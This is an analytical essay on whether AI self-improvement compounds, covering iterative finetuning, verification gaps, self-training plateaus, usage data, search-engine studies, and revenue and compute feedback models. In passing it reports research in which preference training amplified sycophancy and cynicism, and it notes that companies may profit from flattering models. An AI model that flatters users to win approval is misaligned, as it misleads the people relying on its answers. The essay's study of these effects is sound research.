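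Repeated training can change how a model behaves even if it learns nothing new about the world. Suppose a model is slightly too optimistic. Its answers will reflect some of that optimism, and training the next model on them might make that model even more optimistic.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave a model one of the traits using a small set of examples, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. GPT-4o-mini rated, on a 100-point scale, how strongly each model showed the trait. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above its starting level.

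They used three training methods but did not apply every method to every trait. One trained the model to imitate chat replies, another to imitate free-form documents, and the third to prefer some answers to others.

| What the model trained on | Starting point for each cycle | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's chat replies | The initial model | Mostly faded or held steady |
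| Its predecessor's documents | The initial model | Amplified in 12 of 270 trials |
| A preference for its predecessor's answers over the initial model's | The predecessor | Amplified reliably |
| The same preference | The initial model | Mostly faded or held steady |

Amplification from chat replies was rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the team started with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the team repeated one successful run ten times with different random seeds, the trait didn't grow in any of the repeats. Amplification also made the models less coherent, and one very "lucky" model replied almost entirely in emojis.

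Preference training was different because it pushed the model in the same direction every cycle. Each cycle made the model more like its predecessor and less like the initial model, so the changes accumulated. The models stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter in some runs. Restarting from the initial model removed nearly all of the accumulation. The only exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

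This suggests that continuous updating is riskier than retraining from a fixed starting point. Cursor carries its weights from one update to the next, as in the third row of the table, but it rewards the model according to users' responses. Roe and colleagues assumed that users would always prefer the newest model's answers, but real users might prefer more flattery up to a point and then find it irritating, which would stop the growth. The experiments also used small datasets and only twelve test questions per trait.

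Above all, the study measured traits rather than capabilities. A model has to produce more correct answers to get better at mathematics, but not to become more superstitious. The results are good evidence of how a developer's training method can magnify a bias, but not of whether skills compound.

### The generation-verification gap

A model that has no outside help can still improve if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. For a model f that produces answers and a verifier g that scores them, it is:

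gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here J is the average quality of the answers. If the gap is positive, a developer can keep the answers that g scores highly and train the next model to produce more like them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

In an invented example, a model gets 40 percent of its answers right, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is about 27 points. If the next model learns to produce exactly these accepted answers and the verifier judges them as before, it will accept all of them. The gap will then be zero, and the model will be stuck at two thirds. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states the general limit that filtering can raise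 accuracy only to the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right), however many answers the model generates.

The gap varies widely between tasks. Song and colleagues tested models of different sizes on small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B, the largest of its family, solved only 8.8 percent of the puzzles but gained 17 points from checking its own answers. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, which suggests that checking takes some skill even when it is easier in principle than solving.

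No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point on factual questions by checking its own answers. If a model never learned who won a particular election, it can't recognise the right name when it happens to guess it. A user who knows the winner can tell the model which name is right.

With some ways of checking their own work, models pretrained with more computing power closed a larger share of the distance between their current accuracy and a perfect score. If this continues, each generation could gain more from checking than the last. But stronger models didn't keep improving for more rounds. In mathematics, the gain from checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for every model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

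Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple account of why this happens. In their model, the gap G drives improvement in both skills. Producing answers improves at a rate α and checking them at a rate β, so the gap changes according to:

dG/dt = −(α − β) × E(G)

E(G), the force that the gap exerts, grows with the gap. They assume that producing improves faster than checking (α > β), so the gap shrinks and improvement slows exponentially towards a limit. If checking improved as fast as producing, the gap would never close and the gains would continue. If checking improved faster, the gains would accelerate. Whether such a loop compounds therefore depends on whether training improves checking at least as much as producing.

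In their experiments, improvement did level off along roughly exponential curves. However, they mostly measured how certain models were of their answers, and a model can be certain but wrong. They also found that limited help from an outside verifier raised the final result by about the same amount no matter when it came. Users' corrections might also be useful even after a model has stopped improving on its own.

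### When the gains run out

More recent experiments mostly show the same levelling off. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas by having it learn from the difference between its own attempts and correct formulas. Its accuracy rose by 2.4 points in the first round, 1.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third, then stopped rising. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran a similar process for six rounds and found little improvement after the third.

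More rounds of self-training can lower a model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues examined R-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own mathematics questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct. This can work at first because, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) shows, a majority vote among a model's answers is often more accurate than a single answer. In a 15-round run with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at round 4 and later declined.

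Wang and colleagues could anticipate the peak by measuring how much each round's data differed from the last round's. They trained a small model on one round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it was at predicting the next round's. By round 3 the difference had reached zero, so the main model was training on more of what it already produced. However, their measure doesn't test whether new data is correct, so a loop that kept producing new mistakes would also score well.

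Generating more data in each round has limits too. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found clear gains when a model trained on 20,000 of its own judgments instead of 5,000. With 40,000, the gains tapered off and performance on two of the tests got worse.

Even with a perfect checker, which these loops lacked, gains may not compound. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs that turn one piece of text into another, such as a full name into initials. The model then trained on the programs that an exact checker found to work. On the easier problems, the first round of training raised the share solved within eight attempts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the second raised it by 1.9. On the harder problems, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

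Strozzi then gave the models up to 64 attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage solved in one of the four training runs.

| | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, starting model | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| Easier problems, after two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder problems, starting model | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder problems, after two rounds | 46.0 | 52.5 |

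The trained model did better with few attempts and worse with many, and the 64-attempt result was the same in all four runs. Training made it more likely to use solutions that the starting model found only occasionally, but less likely to find unusual ones. This helps someone who wants a working program quickly, but it leaves less for later rounds to learn from, because the loop can use only solutions that the model sometimes finds.

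Strozzi used one small model and ran only two rounds of training. He describes a study with the opposite result, ProRL, in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks solved problems that it had failed at every attempt before training. ProRL took steps to keep the model exploring, which Strozzi's loop didn't. He responds that a model can appear to score zero because it was given too few attempts, as happened with some kinds of problem in his own tests. Researchers haven't settled whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do, and the answer may depend on how long the training runs and how much it encourages exploration.

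### Can users reward work they can't judge?

Users may set a similar ceiling. If a user can't tell a brilliant answer from a good one, she will rate them the same, and training on her ratings can't teach the model to prefer the brilliant one. As the model improves, she will miss more of the differences that matter. On this argument, a loop based on user approval should slow down as the model approaches its users' skill and stop somewhere near it.

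The closest evidence comes from language models acting as judges. When Song and colleagues kept the judge the same and used stronger models to produce the answers, the gap shrank because the stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. People may also find these mistakes harder to detect, but the experiment doesn't show where their limits are. Sun and colleagues argue that relying only on data labelled by people restricts a model's ability to surpass those people.

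However, people can often judge work that they couldn't have done. Someone who could never have found a proof may still follow it, and a diner can choose the better of two soups without knowing how to cook. If a model sometimes produces work slightly better than its users could, and they recognise it, training can make such work more common. The model could then surpass its users' own abilities, but only as far as they can recognise better work.

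How much this helps depends on the task and the judge. Small models couldn't take advantage of how easy sudoku solutions are to check, and a patient may be no better at comparing two diagnoses than at making one. Comparisons also get harder as the worst answers are eliminated. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which a model compared answers in pairs, and the benefit generally fell with each round because the remaining wrong answers were the ones the judge was most likely to mistake for correct ones.

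Outcomes can reveal quality that nobody could have judged in advance. The programmer's accountant may not understand any of the code in her invoice function, but he can check whether its totals match the bank statement. The cake in Silver and Sutton's example may taste better than an expert expected from the recipe. When a developer can record such outcomes, they are the strongest reply to the ceiling argument, because a model can learn something from them that no user knew.

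A developer with many users can also draw on more knowledge than any one of them has. An accountant may correct the tax rules in an invoice function, a Canadian customer may correct the date format, and a programmer may correct how it handles refunds. A model trained on their corrections could write a better function than any of the three users could, even though none of them judged all of it. The model might also combine what they taught it to reach conclusions that none of them had considered, since computation can extract more from the same evidence.

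Song and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they combined automatic checks. The best single check raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy by 2.5 points. Keeping only answers that passed three different checks raised it by 3.65 points, because each check caught some mistakes that the others missed.

Pooling many people's verdicts on the same answer can't remove a bias they share. If 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If a liking for flattery makes each judge wrong 60 percent of the time instead, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Voting can also hide rare expertise. If only one user in a thousand knows that a tax rule changed last month, her thumbs-down will make little difference, but a written correction that cites the new rule gives the developer something to check.

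## What a larger user base adds: data, revenue and compute

A chatbot with ten times as many users receives roughly ten times as many corrections, but many of them point out mistakes its developer already knows about. If ninety-nine programmers have complained that an invoice function mishandles refunds, the hundredth complaint adds little. A larger user base also brings in more money, which the developer can spend on chips to improve the model even if new feedback no longer helps.

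### What ten times the data buys

Researchers often describe diminishing returns to data with a power law, the kind of curve that Patel thought might apply to copies of a model:

error = k × D^(−a)

D is the amount of data, k sets the starting level, and a determines how quickly errors fall. In an invented example, suppose a is 0.1 and a model trained on a million user records fails on 20 percent of requests. Training on ten times as many records would multiply the failure rate by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79.

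| Records | Failure rate | Points gained from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20.0% | |
| 10 million | 15.9% | 4.1 |
| 100 million | 12.6% | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 10.0% | 2.6 |

Halving the failure rate takes a thousand times as much data, and halving it again takes another thousandfold increase. For a loop like this to compound, cutting failures from 20 to 15.9 percent would have to attract more than ten times as much use. If the exponent were as large as 0.5, ten times the data would remove about two thirds of the failures. But no leading developer appears to have published the exponent for its usage data, so the best measurements come from older products.

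### What search engines learned from clicks

Search engines learned from their users long before chatbots existed. When someone clicks on a result, the engine uses that click to rank results for the next person. In principle, better rankings attract more searches, which bring more clicks.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) measured both halves of this loop for Microsoft's Bing. It used Bing's internal logs to estimate how often people clicked on results for new queries as Bing collected more data. Each tenfold increase in data raised the click-through rate by about the same number of percentage points. The paper predicted that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

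To measure how much quality affects use, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 people. They offered some Google users $10 to try Bing, and for some of these users a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These people rated Bing's quality significantly lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could have been zero or as much as 9 points. When the researchers simulated the whole loop between use and quality, neither the feedback from use to quality nor access to Google's data made much difference to market shares. They call the simulation more speculative than the rest of their work because it depends on strong assumptions about the data.

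This is unusually direct evidence of a weak user-driven loop, but it may not apply to chatbots. People already search for most of the things they want to find, so better rankings give them few new reasons to search. But a chatbot that learns to prepare tax returns can attract work that nobody gave it before.

Data can also matter much more to a small company. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data behind its results. Extra data substantially improved the results for rare queries, which made up 74 percent of the traffic, but did almost nothing for popular ones. Outside assessors, who didn't know which search engine had produced the results, rated Cliqz about as highly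 as Google on popular queries but much lower on rare ones.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if Bing already had enough data that adding more brought smaller gains, while Cliqz did not. A kind of request that comes up once in a million has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 records, a 63 percent chance in a million, and is almost certain to appear in ten million. After that, more records only add examples of a kind of request already in the data.

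Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using data from the market leader. When the smaller engine lost access to that data, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. Work on forecasting at Amazon found that a longer history made predictions more accurate, again with diminishing returns.

All of these results treat data as a single quantity, but a company can get more data by adding users or by learning more about each one. Klein and colleagues point to a 2023 model by the economists Hagiu and Wright, which distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user's history. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) reports that the two reinforced each other in data from Yahoo, because more data about each person makes learning across people more efficient. An earlier paper, *The Effect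 of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* (Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz, 2018), had found that personal information greatly sped up learning.

The same may be true of chatbots. A year of the programmer's conversations might show whether her date format is only a local preference, which a single correction can't. Studies that count only queries could therefore underestimate what a company gains from having many long-term users.

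### More conversations, better at what?

The clearest published measurement for language models uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts written by Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge exam.

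| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena prompts but did not improve general knowledge. The gains on Arena prompts also diminished as the share of Arena data grew. Raising that share from zero to 30 percent added 19.2 percentage points to the win rate, while raising it from 30 to 70 percent added only 7.2.

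The total amount of training stayed fixed, so using more Arena data meant using less of other data, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra data. Singh and colleagues did little tuning and regard their gains as a lower bound. Many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they wrote the paper partly to complain that the site favoured larger competitors. They disclose this, and it doesn't obviously affect the training experiment.

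Part of the gain may come from repetition. Singh and colleagues examined nearly 200,000 single-turn prompts that Cohere received through the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates cut the total by an average of 20 percent. About 7 percent of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. A model trained on one month's prompts can therefore do better on the next month's without becoming more capable.

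But what people ask for also changes. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A developer that stopped collecting conversations would eventually be training its models for what people used to ask. Much of the value of fresh usage data may come from keeping up with demand, which matters commercially but won't necessarily help a model build its successor.

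### Common requests and hard ones

Usage data can improve a model's most advanced capabilities only if people bring it work that tests them, and most people don't. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, while computer programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages. The study covered consumer accounts and left out companies and programmers who use OpenAI's models through other software, so the share of technical work across all of OpenAI's customers was probably higher.

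The Arena attracts more developers, but it limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most large programming projects. Singh and colleagues mention that a released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users asking typical questions, rather than how well it performs in long tasks with serious consequences. This criticism is of the Arena as a test, but training data from the same source would have the same gap.

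The counterargument is that a large service receives many unusual requests even if they make up a tiny share of the total. Suppose one request in a million is a hard research problem whose outcome the developer could eventually check. A service that handles a million requests a day would receive one of these daily, while one that handles a billion would receive a thousand, or 365,000 a year. That could be a valuable training set, and the smaller service would need 1,000 years to collect as many.

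Those requests would be hard to find. If a filter caught every one of them but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary requests, the thousand good examples would be mixed in with ten million others. The developer could narrow the search by looking for long conversations or software projects with tests. But it might still miss the most useful cases, because customers with valuable research often use business accounts whose data the developer can't train on by default.

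The Cliqz results partly support the counterargument, since rare queries were the ones that extra data improved. However, a rare search query isn't necessarily difficult. It might be the name of a small shop, and a few clicks would be enough to identify the right address. A rare research request may take weeks to complete, and the user may never report whether the result was right. The search evidence therefore gives more reason to expect a large user base to broaden an AI's knowledge than to deepen its research ability.

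### Does the company with the most users pull ahead?

If data from users were decisive, the most popular company would improve fastest, attract still more users and widen its lead. Klein and colleagues summarise an economic model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which information about users makes further innovation cheaper. A smaller company might invent something better, but the leader can copy it at lower cost. Investors expect this, so they don't fund the smaller company.

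In that model, once nobody can threaten the leader's position, the leader and its remaining competitors have less reason to invest in improvement. A strong data advantage could therefore lead to both monopoly and slower progress, which is nearly the opposite of recursive self-improvement.

Language models have not followed this pattern so far. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by about four months. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer doesn't see their conversations. If the leading companies had learned a lot from usage data that nobody else could obtain, we might expect a longer lag.

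But a short lag doesn't show that usage data is worth little. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, and acquire some of what that model learned from its users. Competitors also copy published methods, hire each other's staff and scrape text that people wrote with a leading model's help. The four-month lag may mostly reflect how quickly improvements spread between developers. Some developers of open-weight models also run popular chatbots, so they have user data too.

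A constant lag in time can also hide a widening gap in capability. If the leading models gain 12 points a year on some scale, a model four months behind is 4 points behind. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the same lag is 8 points. A better test of the data advantage would compare fields. If leading companies were further ahead in work where they have many private records of real outcomes than in work that outsiders can easily copy, usage data would be the more likely cause.

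Popularity can also last for reasons unrelated to learning. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent chose Bing. But a third of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks kept it once they were free to choose. Many had expected it to be worse than it was. A chatbot company might likewise keep its customers through habit, or because its software has saved their preferences, even if its model isn't the best.

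### From subscriptions to chips

A developer can spend subscription revenue on whatever limits progress most, whether that is computing power, expert-written examples or researchers' salaries, although the payments don't show what its model did wrong. A customer who asks only for help with letters can therefore help pay for training in mathematics, and what the money buys isn't limited by what she knows. A thousand identical payments are also worth a thousand times as much as one, which isn't true of a thousand identical corrections.

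The two loops also depend on different customers. People who use a free chatbot supply conversations but cost money to serve, and the chips that answer their questions can't train the next model at the same time. A business may pay a lot but keep its data out of training. A developer could therefore have a strong money loop and learn almost nothing from the customers who pay it the most.

Relying on revenue has some of the same problems as relying on user approval. If flattery keeps people subscribed, a company has a reason to sell a flattering model even when no ratings enter the training data. But a company can notice this and choose not to, whereas a training algorithm optimizes whatever reward it is given.

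Revenue and capital spending have both grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Two later figures are unconfirmed. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) relied on a single source, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cited unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before.

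That is more than five times the combined revenue that unconfirmed reports attribute to OpenAI and Anthropic. The four companies have other large businesses, and not all of the spending is for AI, but the comparison fits what Cunningham and colleagues say, that AI laboratories pay for most of their work with outside investment. For now, a better model brings in money largely because investors expect customers to pay later. This can make the loop stronger than current revenue would allow, but it also makes the loop depend on that expectation.

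### When research and money reinforce each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines the money loop with the loop in which AI speeds up research. It starts from a standard kind of growth model in which ideas become harder to find, then divides the economy into sectors that help one another. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research.

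In this model, automating research creates two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback passes from one sector to another, as in the example of software and chips. Economic feedback works through output, because a richer economy can finance more research. If the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

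Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI development. To find the overall strength of the feedback, they list how much a 1 percent increase in each stock (algorithms, training compute, data and so on) speeds up the growth of every other one. A single number, the dominant eigenvalue of that table, then gives the factor by which effects grow as they keep circulating. After some algebra, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the gains from three routes add up to more than 1:

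| Route | How the improvement returns |
|---|---|
| AI helps with research | Better algorithms → more capable models → faster research → better algorithms |
| Money buys training compute and data | More capable models → larger budget → more chips and data → more capable models |
| Money buys compute for research | Better algorithms → more capable models → larger budget → more experiments and research agents → better algorithms |

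They quantify only the first route, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect large economic loops to be slower. Their survey-based figures imply a gain of about 0.6 for that route.

Some of their other figures allow a rough guess at the second route. Raising a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15 percent more training compute, so this route would sustain itself if each point increased the compute budget by at least 15 percent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Epoch puts the recent rise in the leading score at about 14 points a year. Revenue has therefore grown by about 8 percent per point, which implies a gain of a little over 0.5.

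Adding 0.5 to 0.6 gives 1.1, which is above the threshold. But 0.5 is probably too high, because it was calculated as if better models caused all of the growth in revenue. Some of that growth came from advertising, sales staff and people discovering what existing models could do. If better models caused only half of it, the total would be about 0.9. The 0.6 is also uncertain, and the total leaves out the third route. We therefore can't tell from this calculation whether the combined loop compounds, but a research loop that seems well below the threshold could exceed it once revenue is included.

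Davidson and colleagues go further with a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In their model, if AI fully automates software research and automates just 5 percent of research in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning it becomes infinite in the equations. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advances quickly enough.

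The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, so it isn't a forecast starting from today. Nothing real grows without limit, so something outside the model must eventually stop the process. The model is useful because it shows that modest automation elsewhere can matter a great deal once software research no longer needs people. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, built their model on this one, so the two calculations aren't independent.

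### The time it takes to go round

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that singularities of this kind are harder to reach than economic models suggest, because the models neglect the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose that each round takes a year and that output grows tenfold in the first year, a hundredfold in the second and a thousandfold in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, but output is still finite on any given date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds have to get shorter. If they take a year, then six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord concludes that singular growth is impossible unless the time for each round rapidly approaches zero.

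Delays are a particular problem for the money loop. Customers have to try a new model, sign contracts and pay, and then the developer has to get chips and find somewhere to run them. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the feedback loop through software has the shortest delays and the one through chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories. A company can move faster by taking existing chips away from other uses, but only until it runs out of chips to move.

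Even a combined gain above 1 might therefore have little effect for years. By Burtsev's formula for the speed of amplification, a loop with a gain of 1.1 and a two-year delay would take at least 14 years to double the effect of an improvement. Investors have been shortening the delay by paying for data centres before the revenue arrives.

### Chips, customers and patience

A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if every AI company tries to do so at once, they bid up the price of chips and electricity, and part of the extra money goes to higher prices. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the things that could slow the expansion of compute. The size of the economy also limits revenue growth. A company with $100 billion of revenue that tripled it every year would reach $24 trillion after five years, close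 to the size of the American economy. Long before then, the money loop could continue only if AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

There is little sign yet that AI is raising productivity enough to drive an explosive loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Executives may not notice gradual changes, and the past three years include much weaker models than those now on sale, but the expected gain is still far below what such a loop would require. AI companies also collect only part of the value they create, and they can't spend the rest on chips. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimated that the benefit to chatbot users is substantially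 greater than the companies' revenue.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Technologik, argues that researchers underestimate how long it takes organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need legal approval, new software and retrained staff before it can use a model that already works. More capable models could help with some of this, but they can't make regulators or courts decide overnight. The essay also considers an economy in which AI agents trade with one another and commission data centres and power stations for further production. Such an economy could grow very fast without waiting for people to buy finished products. It would still have to build physical things and comply with laws, so growth would be rapid but without a sudden takeoff, according to the essay.

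Until revenue from customers covers the spending, investors have to pay the difference, and the size of each commitment makes mistakes expensive. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that he couldn't buy a trillion dollars of compute a year for 2027, even if revenue seemed likely to keep growing tenfold, because the company would go bankrupt if growth turned out to be fivefold or came a year late. A developer that plans for tenfold growth and gets fivefold has ordered twice as much compute as its customers can pay for.

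A cautious developer will therefore buy less compute than its own forecasts would justify, which weakens the loop. A bold one keeps the loop strong for as long as its investors believe the forecasts. If investors lose confidence, the loop can run in reverse. The developer has less money for training, so its next model improves by less than expected, which gives investors another reason to hold back.
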